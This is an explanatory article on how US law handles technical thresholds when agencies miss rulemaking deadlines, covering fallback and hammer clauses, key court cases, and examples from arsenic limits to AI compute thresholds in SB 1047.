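# What Happens to Technical Thresholds in Law When Agencies Miss Rulemaking Deadlines

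## What is a statutory fallback rule, and why would a technical threshold need one?

A statutory fallback rule, or fallback clause, specifies what applies if a government agency misses its deadline. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, included one. If the responsible state agency had set no new threshold by 1 January 2027, the original definition of a covered AI model would have stayed in force until it did.

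Such clauses matter most for technical thresholds, the numbers and measurable tests that decide who or what a law covers. Examples include a pollution limit, the fat content below which a food may carry a "low fat" label, and the amount of computation above which an AI developer has safety duties. When an agency is late with a threshold, rather than with advice, people may be unable to tell whether the law applies to them.

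American lawyers often speak of "hammers." *Statutory Hammers* (2026), a law-review essay, uses the word for strong default rules that take effect when an agency fails to act in time. Some fallback clauses are weaker, such as the one in SB 1047, which would have left things as they were. The term "hammer clause" is therefore best kept for fallbacks that bring in a new and usually harsher rule.

### How an agency comes to set the number

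A legislature can write a number into a statute, or it can delegate the choice by ordering or permitting an agency to set the number by rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, defines a rule as essentially an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Rulemaking includes amending and repealing rules, so an agency that wants to change a threshold generally follows the same procedure as one setting it for the first time.

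Legislatures usually delegate to agencies because agencies have technical knowledge that legislators lack. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) lists this reason first and notes that Congress can still change the law if it dislikes the result. Agencies can also update a definition more often than a legislature can, because a bill has more places to fail than a rule does, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. The paper gives the example of the US export control on supercomputers, which in the 1990s depended on how many millions of theoretical operations a machine could perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that threshold. The Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete.

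A threshold set by an agency is easier to challenge in court than one written into a statute, and the officials who set it do not answer directly to voters, as legislators do. Many laws divide the work by putting a broad definition in the statute and having the agency supply and update a detailed one.

The usual procedure is notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency drafts a proposal and publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, giving its legal authority and the terms or subject of the rule. Anyone may then send written comments, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must consider them and may change the proposal. It then publishes the final rule with its answers to the comments and a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Under section 553 of the Act, the rule generally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication. The White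 House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews rules classed as "significant", once before the proposal and again before the final version. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, says such a review typically takes about two and a half months.

The comment period and the waiting period add up to about two months on paper, but an average federal rulemaking takes between one and two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018). That estimate rests on two studies. Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell found an average of 511 days, and Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found an average of about 18 months. In the Yackees' data, half of all rules were final within 13 months, but a quarter took 41 months or longer. Times also varied by agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial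 markets, took a median of 8 months, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 24.

Even these figures leave out part of the work. Atherley (2015) points out in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* that studies usually count from the proposal to the final rule, and a complex proposal may take years to prepare before anyone outside the agency sees it. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a blog post on a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts from when an agency first lists a rule on its published agenda. By that measure, economically significant rules take about two and a half years on average, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). All of these figures are federal. California's agencies work under the state's own procedure statute, and their averages may be different.

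Much of this time goes on work that an agency cannot safely skip. EPA once received more than 50,000 comments on whether to regulate greenhouse gases. An agency that handles comments carelessly risks losing the rule in court, where judges set aside rules that they find "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges show almost no leniency because of a tight deadline. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) reports that only two of the 103 federal appeals decisions it examined hinted at a gentler standard for an agency facing one. Congress can exempt a rule from notice and comment, and an agency can skip the procedure for "good cause", but courts have held that a statutory deadline is not good cause by itself.

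### Why legislatures attach a date, and why agencies miss it

When a statute delegates a rulemaking without a deadline, the agency decides when to act, and it has many other demands on its time. Federal agencies publish more than 2,000 final rules a year on average, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A statutory deadline moves a rule up the queue. Without one, the agency would be free to take up other rules first, as the administrative-law teaching text on Open Casebook explains. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) treats timing as a means of political control, alongside appointments, budgets and White House review.

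Only about 8% of the rulemakings in Gersen and O'Connell's data had a statutory deadline. But deadlines are common in environmental and public health law, and Congress also tends to impose them after a disaster. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, it gave the Coast Guard one year to set standards for devices that monitor the level and pressure in oil tanks.

Many deadlines give the agency between 12 and 24 months, which is about as long as an average rulemaking takes. An agency that works at an ordinary pace will therefore miss its deadline much of the time, and the drafting that precedes a proposal makes a miss more likely.

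Agencies often miss rulemaking deadlines. Atherley counted more than 1,400 missed deadlines between 1995 and 2014 and estimated that agencies met fewer than half. Gersen and O'Connell, looking at 1988 to 2003, found that agencies met only 27%. Some of the difference may come from counting methods, since Atherley treats temporary rules as compliance and gives agencies the benefit of the doubt where a date is uncertain. Wu cites an average overrun of 386 days, and 508 days for significant actions.

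Agencies miss deadlines partly because legislators often cannot know how long a technical question will take, and sometimes impose many deadlines at once. The hazardous-waste amendments of 1984 alone set at least 44 for EPA (Mastrodimos 2023). The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis, required more than 400 rules within a year; by May 2023 agencies had written 224. Gersen and O'Connell estimate that deadlines speed up a rulemaking by around 100 days on average. But a drafter who gives a federal agency a deadline for setting a threshold should plan for the agency to miss it.

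### A late revision and a missing number

What a missed date does depends on whether a number already exists.

Sometimes a threshold already exists, and the agency is late in revising it. EPA set its standards for lead in household dust in 2001. In 2009 it granted a petition to update them in light of new evidence about the danger to children, but eight years later it had still not proposed a change. By then, Sylvester (2024) notes, the American Academy of Pediatrics had called the standards "obsolete". Congress had set no fixed date for the update, but the delay had the same effect on the threshold as a missed deadline. Inspectors still had a figure for identifying a hazard, but scientists no longer trusted it.

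In other cases there is no number at all. The Coast Guard missed its one-year deadline for the tank devices, and a lawsuit over the missing standards reached a federal appeals court in 2000, ten years after Congress passed the law. Tanker owners cannot install equipment to meet a standard that does not exist. When the missing item is a threshold, everything that depends on it is uncertain too. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that when a law's scope is unclear, some companies comply with duties they may not have, and others fail to comply without knowing it.

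In the statistics on lateness, Atherley separates direct mandates, where a new law demands a particular action, from periodic reviews, such as the Department of Energy's duty to revisit its energy-efficiency standards at regular intervals. The analysis concentrates on direct mandates, which made up nearly 2,600 of the 4,320 deadlines in the data. A mandate can order a revision as well as a first rule, but there is less evidence on routine updates, which are what an AI threshold would mostly need.

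Drafting determines whether a missed deadline leaves the law with no threshold or only an outdated one. If the legislature writes a starting number into the statute, the law has a threshold from the first day, and a slow agency can only delay its revision. But the legislature can create a gap almost by accident if it makes that number expire on a fixed date and relies on the agency's figure from then on. If the agency has not set a figure by that date, the law has no threshold. SB 1047 had this structure, but its fallback clause closed the gap.

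### What can follow a missed deadline

A legislature has roughly seven options for handling a missed rulemaking deadline. All except silence require the drafter to have something to fall back on, which limits the options available for a given threshold.

| When the date passes | What the option requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The statute is silent | Nothing | Oil Pollution Act of 1990 |
| The old number continues (default-continuation clause) | A number already in force | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
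| A harsher rule takes effect (hammer clause) | A blunt rule that legislators can write themselves | Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 |
| The proposed rule becomes final (deemed-final clause) | A published proposal | Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 |
| Interim criteria apply | A temporary test that is good enough to start with | Executive Order 14110 (2023) |
| Another body decides case by case | A body able to judge individual cases | Clean Air Act, section 112(j) |
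| The duties wait | Tolerance for delay, sometimes limited by a longstop date, after which the duties begin regardless | Dodd-Frank Act, title VII |

Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, solved the same problem in a way any legislature could use, though it was not a statute. It directed the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report, and set a computing threshold that applied until the department did so.

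Interim criteria of this sort resemble a default-continuation clause, since under both a number from the original text governs while the agency works on a rule. But drafters intend interim criteria to apply until the agency sets its first number, and these criteria need no deadline. A default-continuation clause takes effect only when the agency misses the deadline for a scheduled replacement.

Some penalties for lateness are not fallback clauses. Congress once withheld part of the budget of certain Department of Transportation offices until they issued a final rule. Such a penalty may hurry an agency, but it does not settle which number applies in the meantime. A default-continuation clause settles the number but gives the agency no new reason to hurry.

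## What happens if the statute does not say what follows a missed deadline?

When Congress sets a deadline but doesn't specify a consequence for missing it, the agency usually keeps its power to act, and a late rule is as binding as one issued on time. Two Supreme Court decisions established this. Neither involved a technical threshold, but they help explain how an outdated one can stay in force for decades.

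### Why a late agency keeps its power

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), which concerned federal grants for job training. The statute required the Secretary of Labor to issue a decision within 120 days if there was reason to think a recipient was misusing the money. Auditors reported problems with two grants to Pierce County, Washington, in September and December 1978. The Labor Department issued its final decisions in 1981, more than two years later. After an internal appeal, the county still owed about $373,000. A federal appeals court held that the county owed nothing, because the Secretary's power to recover the money had expired on the 120th day.

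The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Marshall wrote that the word "shall" next to a date was not enough to remove an agency's power, and that the public should not lose money because its officials had been negligent. Someone harmed by the delay had a less drastic remedy, which was to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to compel a decision. The Court also reasoned that a private plaintiff controls whether a complaint is filed on time, while the Secretary had to resolve a whole dispute, which depended partly on other people. The congressional record supported this reading. A sponsor of the bill had asked on the House floor whether a missed date would affect the Secretary's jurisdiction, and the author of the deadline agreed that it would not.

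Some lower courts had used a clear test, under which an agency loses its power to act only if the statute both sets a deadline and specifies a consequence for missing it. Here the U.S. Supreme Court found support for that test in its own earlier decisions but did not adopt it. In a footnote, it left open the possibility that a deadline could bar later action even if the statute did not say so.

The Court went further in *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003). A 1992 law required the Commissioner of Social Security to assign each eligible retired coal miner, before 1 October 1993, to a coal company that would help pay for the retiree's health benefits. About 10,000 retirees received their first assignment after the deadline. Five companies challenged some 600 of those assignments, and the Court upheld them by six votes to three. Justice Souter described the date as "a spur to prompt action, not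 as a bar to tardy completion". He added that Congress had passed the law six years after *Brock* and presumably knew that courts would not read a deadline with no stated consequence as a cutoff.

The 1992 law provided other sources of money for retirees whom the Commissioner had not assigned to any company. The companies argued that Congress had chosen this as the permanent consequence of missing the deadline. The Court read the provision as only a default rule to ensure that every retiree's benefits had some source of funding, and refused to treat it as a command "to forgo something better for all time". On the same reasoning, a fallback clause that keeps an old threshold in force would not normally stop the agency from replacing that threshold after the deadline.

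Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the Commissioner's power to assign retirees ended with the deadline, because it came only from a command with a time limit. He compared it to a landowner's permission to cut Christmas trees "before December 15", which ends on that date. He accepted that the result might differ where an agency has a separate grant of authority. Even on his reasoning, then, an agency with a standing power to issue rules, as EPA has for drinking water, would probably keep that power after a missed deadline. His argument applies more strongly to an agency whose only power to change a threshold comes from an order to do so by a certain day, though the majority's view is the law. Justice Thomas objected that officials can now ignore a deadline "with impunity" if Congress names no penalty.

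Both cases concerned decisions about particular parties, while a threshold usually comes from a general rule. Lower courts have applied the same principle to rules. In 2010, in *National Petrochemical & Refiners Association v. EPA*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on both decisions when it upheld renewable-fuel requirements that EPA had issued after the statutory deadline.

### Where an old number exists: arsenic in drinking water

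A rule already in force stays in force until the agency amends or repeals it. If the agency misses a deadline for revising a threshold, the old number continues to apply, even if the statute has no clause saying so. The old US limit on arsenic in drinking water applied for 17 years after the first deadline for a new one.

The arsenic limit was 50 micrograms per liter, or 50 parts per billion. The US Public Health Service adopted it in 1942 for drinking water on interstate carriers, such as trains, and gave no reason for choosing that level, according to EPA (2000), the agency's proposal for a stricter limit. In 1962 the service introduced a stricter level of 10 micrograms but kept 50 as the point at which officials should reject a water supply. EPA adopted the 50-microgram limit as an interim standard in 1975. In 1986 Congress made that standard a regular one and told EPA to revise it by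 1989, a deadline that was followed by three more.

| Deadline | Who set it | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|
| New standard by 1989 | Congress, in 1986 | Missed it |
| New standard by November 1995 | A consent decree, after a citizen suit | Put the rule off in early 1995 |
| Proposal by 1 January 2000 | Congress, in 1996 | Proposed 5 micrograms on 22 June 2000 |
| Final rule by 1 January 2001, later moved to 22 June 2001 | Congress, in 1996 and 2000 | Set a limit of 10 micrograms on 22 January 2001 |

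Scientific uncertainty explains much of the delay. Tiemann's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001) attributes the missed 1989 date to EPA's long review of how dangerous arsenic is at low doses. EPA postponed the rule again in 1995 to study the health effects further and look for treatment methods that small utilities could afford. The trade publication edie reported in *Legal challenge speeds up arsenic reduction proposal* that the White House budget office had blocked the 2000 proposal, which came out only after an environmental group sued.

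Even after issuing the final rule, EPA gave water systems until 23 January 2006 to comply, the longest period the law allowed. In March 2001, under a new administration, the agency postponed the rule's effective date to review the science and the costs. EPA (2001) told water systems that the standard would remain 50 micrograms until the 2006 compliance date. EPA confirmed the limit of 10 micrograms in October 2001, and the next month Congress approved a ban on spending money to delay the rule further.

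Throughout this period, water utilities could look up the limit and know whether they complied, but people who drank the water bore a health risk. In 1988, EPA estimated that lifelong exposure at 50 micrograms would cause one to three skin cancers per 1,000 people. The agency usually aims for a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million in drinking water, so by that estimate the legal limit allowed at least ten times the highest risk in that range.

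Later research added cancers of the lung and bladder. In its final rule, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001), EPA estimated that a limit of 10 would prevent 37 to 56 cases of these two cancers a year, including 21 to 30 deaths. About 13 million people were then drinking water above the new limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2010).

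If EPA had adopted a limit of 10 in mid-1989 and allowed the same five years for compliance, utilities would have met it about eleven and a half years earlier than they did. At EPA's estimate of 21 to 30 deaths a year, the delay would have led to roughly 250 to 350 deaths. This rough estimate ignores the years that a cancer takes to develop. EPA's annual figures are also uncertain, because they rest largely on data from Taiwanese villages with far higher exposure and poorer diets.

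It also assumes that a rule issued on time would have been strict, which is doubtful. In 1985 EPA had proposed 50 micrograms as its health goal, partly because some scientists thought people might need a little arsenic in their diet. In 1989 EPA's Science Advisory Board found the Taiwanese data inconclusive about cancer at the doses Americans received. A rule issued on time might have kept the old limit, and researchers produced the evidence for a lower one during part of the delay. That argument is weaker for the delay after March 1999, when the National Research Council recommended a stricter standard. Utilities did not have to meet one for almost seven more years.

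Most utilities with arsenic above 10 micrograms per liter had little legal reason to treat their water before the limit changed. *US drinking water quality*, a review of contaminants, reports that exposure to arsenic from public supplies fell by about 17% after the new limit took effect, and by an average of 37% in the New England systems that started with the highest levels. The new limit may still be too high. *Case-Control Study of Arsenic in Drinking Water and Lung Cancer* cites a National Research Council estimate that lifelong exposure at 10 micrograms per liter could cause as many as one lung or bladder cancer for every 300 people.

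### Where no number exists: "gluten-free"

The Food Allergen Labeling and Consumer Protection Act of 2004 ordered FDA to define "gluten-free" for food labels. People with celiac disease, whose immune systems react to gluten in wheat, barley and rye, rely on the term to choose safe food. The act gave FDA two years to propose a definition and four years, until August 2008, to finalize it. FDA proposed one in January 2007 but did not publish the final rule until 5 August 2013, five years late. Food labeled "gluten-free" must now contain less than 20 parts per million of gluten, among other conditions. FDA chose that limit largely because laboratories could not reliably measure smaller amounts across different foods.

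Manufacturers had until August 2014 to comply. Before then, they could print "gluten-free" on a package as long as the claim was truthful and not misleading, which is the general test for food labels. No federal limit determined when the claim became false, so a company that allowed 50 parts per million of gluten could make the same claim as one that allowed 5. Shoppers had no simple way to tell them apart. Some private certifiers set their own limits, such as 10 parts per million. When FDA issued the rule, it estimated that about 5% of foods labeled "gluten-free" contained 20 parts per million or more.

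The gap did limited damage because the claim was voluntary and the ban on misleading labels still applied. Most products already met the standard FDA eventually chose, but labels on the rest could reassure people with celiac disease about food that might harm them.

### When a duty depends on a definition nobody has finished

Sometimes a legislature writes duties in full but leaves an agency to define an important term, so the duties could take effect before the term is defined. Congress anticipated this problem in the Dodd-Frank Act's reform of swaps, which are contracts to exchange future payments, such as fixed-rate interest for variable-rate interest. Under section 754, the new provisions would take effect 360 days after enactment, on 16 July 2011, but any provision that "requires a rulemaking" would take effect no sooner than 60 days after the agency published its final rule.

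That left some provisions in between. They needed no rule of their own, but they used terms such as "swap" and "swap dealer", which Congress had told regulators to define further. The Act already defined "swap" at length, but firms could not be sure exactly what the definition covered. Other provisions, due to take effect on the same day, repealed the exemptions under which much of the swaps market had operated. Traders worried that existing contracts might become unlawful or unenforceable that day.

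The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main swaps regulator, proposed temporary relief in June 2011, took public comment and issued a final order on 14 July, two days before the effective date. Provisions that required a rule would wait, as section 754 provided. The CFTC granted temporary relief from provisions that relied on unfinished definitions and from the repeal of the old exemptions. The remaining provisions took effect. The relief was to end by 31 December 2011, but the CFTC extended it because the definitions were still not ready. Regulators published the definition of a swap dealer, with its dollar threshold, in May 2012, and the further definition of "swap" in August, more than a year after the original effective date.

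Section 754 prevented some of the confusion, but the CFTC had to use its separate exemption power to deal with the rest. An agency without such a power could have offered firms little more than a promise not to enforce the law for a while. A drafter who wants duties to wait for a definition should list the duties that depend on it, because people can disagree about whether a provision "requires" a rule.

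American tax law has the most developed answer, because Congress often tells the Treasury to write regulations that never appear. The US Tax Court distinguishes between statutes that leave open "whether" a rule applies and those that leave open only "how". In *Estate of Neumann v. Commissioner* (1996), the estate of a foreigner living abroad argued that it did not owe the tax on gifts that skip a generation, because the Treasury had not issued the regulations Congress had called for on such estates. The court held that Congress had already decided that the tax applied and had left only the method to the Treasury, so the estate had to pay. In *Alexander v. Commissioner* (1990), the statute limited deductions only to the extent set out in regulations. The Treasury had written none, so the limit did not apply.

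It can be hard to tell whether a provision takes effect without the regulations it mentions. In *15 West 17th Street LLC v. Commissioner* (2016), a company claimed a deduction of about $64.5 million for giving up development rights over a historic building in Manhattan, but it lacked the usual detailed receipt from the charity. The statute excused a donor from that requirement if the charity reported the gift to the tax authorities under regulations the Treasury "may prescribe". The Treasury had issued none. A majority of the Tax Court held that the exception did not take effect without them, partly because "may" had left the Treasury free not to act.

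A technical threshold usually raises a "whether" question, because it determines who has the duty. If a statute imposes duties on developers of AI models above a computing threshold but leaves the number entirely to an agency, a court that followed the Tax Court's approach would probably find that nobody had those duties until the agency set the number. A statute with its own workable definition, which the agency may only refine, is closer to *Neumann*, and its duties could begin on time. Other courts do not have to follow the Tax Court when they interpret other kinds of statute, so a drafter who wants either result would do better to state it in the statute.

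## What can a court do about a late rule?

A court can order an agency to issue an overdue rule by a certain date, but it cannot write the rule. The old threshold therefore applies until the lawsuit and the rulemaking end, and a law that had no threshold still has none during that time. Under *Brock*, an agency keeps its power to act after missing a deadline, so a deadline suit is often the only legal remedy when the statute has no fallback clause.

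### How a deadline suit works

Section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act directs courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". To use it, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury. Sylvester notes in *Compelling Compliance* that wanting the government to obey the law is not enough. A company that loses money because of the delay could qualify, and so could people who breathe the pollution that the overdue rule would limit.

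The plaintiff must also identify a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take, because a court can compel only that kind of action. The Supreme Court set this test in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), where environmental groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management was failing to protect wild land from off-road vehicles. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the groups were challenging the bureau's overall management of the land. Justice Scalia's opinion gave an agency's failure to issue a rule by a statutory deadline as an example of a failure that meets the test.

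Most overdue thresholds pass this test easily, but weak wording in the statute can defeat a suit. The Congressional Research Service gives two examples. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected a claim about overfished river herring because the statute said only that the government "may" prepare a plan. Another court found that a duty to "continue to review" environmental procedures did not include a duty to finish the review, even though the Interior Department had left its review inactive for more than six years. A suit over a late threshold could fail in the same way if the law only tells the agency to keep the threshold under review. The Clean Air Act is firmer because it requires EPA, at fixed intervals, either to revise certain limits or to publish a finding that they need no revision.

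If the plaintiff wins, the court orders the agency to act, usually by a set date, and may demand progress reports. The Supreme Court wrote in *Norton* that a court has "no power to specify what the action must be". Anyone who wants to contest the number the agency chooses has to bring a second lawsuit against the finished rule. An agency that ignores the order risks contempt of court, but Wu reports that judges have rarely imposed penalties. They have briefly jailed federal agency officials in only four known instances.

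Many environmental statutes offer a simpler route through citizen-suit provisions. The Clean Air Act lets "any person" sue EPA in a federal trial court for failing to perform a duty that the law does not leave to its discretion. A missed statutory date normally proves the violation, so the parties argue mainly about the new date. If EPA wants more time than the plaintiffs propose, it must show that it cannot possibly finish sooner. Other priorities and the prospect of a better rule are not sufficient reasons.

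### Does a missed deadline oblige the court to act?

Plaintiffs who rely on section 706(1) face a less certain test, because the federal appeals courts disagree about what a missed deadline proves. Where the statute sets no date, most courts weigh six factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*. In that case, the plaintiffs wanted the Federal Communications Commission to decide whether AT&T owed telephone customers refunds for alleged overcharges. The D.C. Circuit drew the factors from its earlier decisions:

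1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. If Congress has indicated how fast the agency should move, that may determine what is reasonable.
3. Courts tolerate less delay where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. The court should consider how speeding up one action would affect the agency's more important work.
5. The court should consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
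6. A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency has no improper motive.

The commission won despite a delay of about five years, largely because it assured the court that it was now moving quickly. Courts often rule differently in health cases. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had spent almost six years on a new limit for workers' exposure to cadmium, a toxic metal, and told the D.C. Circuit that it had other rules to write. The court said the delay was too long given the danger to workers, and ordered the agency to issue a final rule within months.

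No fixed period makes a delay unreasonable. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey in which courts often found delays unreasonable after two or three years. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, allows longer delays. It has called a delay of more than six years "egregious", and in an April 2026 pesticide case it noted that four years was below its usual threshold (Ninth Circuit, 2026).

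When the statute does set a date, the Tenth Circuit compels the agency to act without weighing the six factors. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Secretary of the Interior had missed a one-year deadline for protecting the habitat of the Rio Grande silvery minnow, an endangered fish, and blamed a backlog caused by a 13-month congressional spending freeze. The court replied that under section 706(1) courts "shall" compel action unlawfully withheld, and that "'shall' means shall". It read "unlawfully withheld" as covering missed statutory deadlines and reserved the six factors for cases of "unreasonable" delay. The Fourth and Ninth Circuits take the same view.

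The D.C. Circuit still weighs the circumstances before ordering an agency to issue a late rule. It cites section 702 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which preserves a court's power to refuse an order on equitable grounds, meaning reasons of fairness and practicality. In both the D.C. and Eighth Circuits, a missed deadline counts against the agency but does not decide the case.

The FDA benefited from this approach in *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991). The law gave it 180 days to act on an application to sell a generic drug, and it admitted repeatedly taking longer. Barr, a drug company, asked for an order covering its own applications. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Congress wanted faster decisions but refused the order. Because the FDA was behind on every company's applications, putting Barr first would have moved everyone else back one place with no net benefit.

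This reasoning fits individual applications better than rules, since a rule can help everyone who is waiting for it. Even so, staff who are writing one rule are not available to write another. The D.C. Circuit does sometimes order agencies to issue overdue rules. In 2000 it told the Coast Guard to issue the oil-tank standards that Congress had required by 1991.

Sylvester argues that balancing lets judges reconsider a priority that Congress has set, and that the factors are loose enough to support almost any result. But Sylvester acknowledges that court orders can also cause delays. A year after a trial court in Washington compelled EPA to issue more than 30 rules, a plaintiff asked the same court to compel nine more, when EPA had already assigned its staff to the earlier ones. Wu calls the Tenth Circuit's approach an outlier, though three circuits now follow it. Balancing has wide influence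 because many statutes send challenges to the D.C. Circuit, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

### Hazardous-waste combustors

A drafter can avoid much of this disagreement by including a citizen-suit provision, as a recent case from Washington illustrates. The case concerned limits on toxic air pollution from about 160 incinerators, kilns and boilers that burn hazardous waste. EPA had last revised the limits in 2008 and should have reviewed them by October 2016 at the latest. Environmental groups sued in October 2022, and EPA began preparing its review that autumn.

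In *Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League v. Regan* (2024), before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, EPA admitted that it was late, so the only dispute was about the date, and the judge did not apply the *TRAC* factors. The plaintiffs had asked for a final rule within 18 months of the court's order. EPA wanted until 14 August 2026 and divided the work into nine phases, with a minimum time for each.

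Judge Amit Mehta examined EPA's schedule phase by phase. He accepted the time EPA had spent measuring pollutants that its limits did not yet cover, because an appeals court had ruled in 2020 that EPA must add such pollutants during the same review. He also excused a delay at one of only three laboratories able to run the tests. But EPA wanted 16 months for its last four phases, at most four of which were outside its control, and the judge allowed ten months. EPA argued that it was also working on 42 other categories of polluter under court-approved settlements, but the judge found that this made a faster schedule difficult, not impossible. On 12 December 2024, he ordered EPA to finish by the end of 2025.

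EPA later asked for more time, and the court moved the date to 29 May 2026. EPA signed the rule that day, 11 weeks before the date it had first requested. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants From Hazardous Waste Combustors* (2026) kept every existing limit because EPA concluded that the limits already protected public health and that no new technology justified stricter ones. The rule added standards for two pollutants previously unregulated at these plants. Boilers burning solid fuel, for example, may emit no more than 6.2 parts per million of hydrogen fluoride and 5 parts per million of hydrogen cyanide. Existing plants have three years to comply. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026), EPA expected no change in air quality because the affected plants already met the new standards.

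The suit also left an older problem unsolved, because EPA could meet the trial court's deadline without correcting limits that it had once declined to defend. EPA had told the D.C. Circuit in 2008 that some of the limits did not meet the Clean Air Act's minimum strictness and that it had to reconsider them. In 2009 the court sent all of the limits back to EPA but left them in force. Earthjustice's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2026), filed for the Sierra Club in August, quotes EPA's statement that the new rule "does not respond to that remand". It asks the D.C. Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order commanding an official to perform a duty. It relies on a 2022 decision in which the court said that plaintiffs need to show less when an agency has ignored a court's order.

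### Lead dust and food safety

The lead-dust case had no statutory date to enforce, so it rested on the petition EPA had granted in 2009. Yeatman points out in *9th Circuit Split Decision Supercharges APA §§ 553(e), 555(b)* that EPA's letter promised only to begin "an appropriate proceeding" and set no deadline. In 2016, advocacy groups asked the Ninth Circuit for a writ of mandamus.

The statute said that EPA "may" amend its lead standards "from time to time as necessary", but the Ninth Circuit found a continuing duty in *In re A Community Voice* (2017). It reasoned that Congress had also said it wanted to eliminate lead-paint hazards "as expeditiously as possible". The court applied the *TRAC* factors, which favored the groups that sued. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, EPA said it planned to propose a rule in 2021 and finish it in 2023. The court gave EPA 90 days to propose one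 and a further year to finalize it. One of the three judges dissented.

EPA issued the rule in June 2019, about four years ahead of its own plan, and lowered the hazard standard for floors from 40 micrograms of lead per square foot to 10. The groups sued again, arguing that the new standard was still too high. In *A Community Voice v. EPA* (2021), the Ninth Circuit sent the rule back to EPA by two votes to one, because the agency had considered more than health in setting the standard. In October 2024, EPA replaced it with a much stricter test, under which any amount of lead that a laboratory can reliably report is a hazard. The first suit had produced a date for the rule, but the groups needed a second suit to challenge the standard itself.

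The FDA Food Safety Modernization Act of January 2011 required FDA to write seven major sets of rules, most of them due in 2012. The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued in a federal court in California in August 2012. In *Center for Food Safety v. Hamburg* (2013), the court held that FDA had broken the law, although the agency argued that the work was complex and that it was making progress. The Ninth Circuit's strict rule applied, but the judge still had discretion over the schedule and first asked both sides to propose one. The court then ordered final rules by 30 June 2015, and in a 2014 settlement the parties agreed on staggered dates running to May 2016.

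One of the resulting rules required that water applied to crops average no more than 126 units of *E. coli* bacteria per 100 milliliters. Growers objected that the testing was impractical. FDA postponed compliance and in 2024 replaced the limit for water used before harvest with a requirement that farms assess their own hazards.

| Threshold | Due | Suit | Court's order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
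| Hazardous-waste combustor limits | October 2016 at the latest | October 2022 | December 2024: finish by end of 2025, later moved to 29 May 2026 | May 2026: old limits kept, standards for two more pollutants added |
| Lead dust on floors | No statutory date; petition granted in 2009 | 2016 | December 2017: propose in 90 days, finalize within a further year | June 2019: 40 micrograms per square foot cut to 10 |
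| Food-safety rules, including a limit on *E. coli* in farm water | Mostly 2012 | August 2012 | June 2013: finish by 30 June 2015, later staggered to May 2016 | September 2015 to May 2016: rules issued; FDA replaced the water limit for growing crops in 2024 |

In these cases, agencies issued a final rule about three to four years after the lawsuit, and no one had to comply until later.

### When the date affects the number

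A delay of a few years can carry a rule into another presidency. EPA must review its limits for large municipal waste incinerators every five years (EPA, 2026), but the limits dated from 2006. Environmental groups sued, and the parties agreed on a date for the new rule. The Biden administration proposed much stricter limits in 2024. The Trump administration's final rule of March 2026 tightened the 2006 limits but was far weaker than the proposal for most pollutants, according to *Final incinerator rule less stringent than Biden-era proposal* (Guillén, 2026).

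Plaintiffs can also use delay to their advantage. EPA missed its deadline for reviewing the air-quality standard for nitrogen oxides, which come mostly from burning fuel. In 2024 it settled a lawsuit by promising to finish by late 2028. Guillén (2026), in *Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump's successor*, reports that the groups that sued agreed in July 2026 to wait until 2029, preferring to keep the old standard for longer. Ryan Maher, a lawyer for one of them, said they did not expect the current administration to act responsibly and hoped the next would be more receptive.

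Critics call some of these agreements "sue and settle". They argue that EPA cannot meet all its deadlines, so choosing which one to meet is a policy decision, and that EPA makes it in private negotiations with environmental groups while the states that must carry out the rules have little say. Defenders see no harm in agreeing on a date for work the law already requires. The nitrogen-oxides agreement gives the critics some support, since the groups chose the date partly for its likely effect on the standard. But the agreement did not settle the standard, and a future EPA will still have to take public comments and defend its choice in court.

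### How late agencies are, and whether deadlines help

Figures on lateness depend heavily on what the researcher counts. Gersen and O'Connell used entries from 1987 to 2003 in the government's published agenda of planned and completed rules. Wu drew on their data for an average overrun of more than a year, which includes only actions that agencies eventually finished, so the true delays were probably longer.

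GAO looked at a narrower group, the actions that the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments required. Wu cites GAO's 2005 finding that EPA missed the deadline for 256 of the 338 actions, or 76%. That count also includes duties other than rulemaking.

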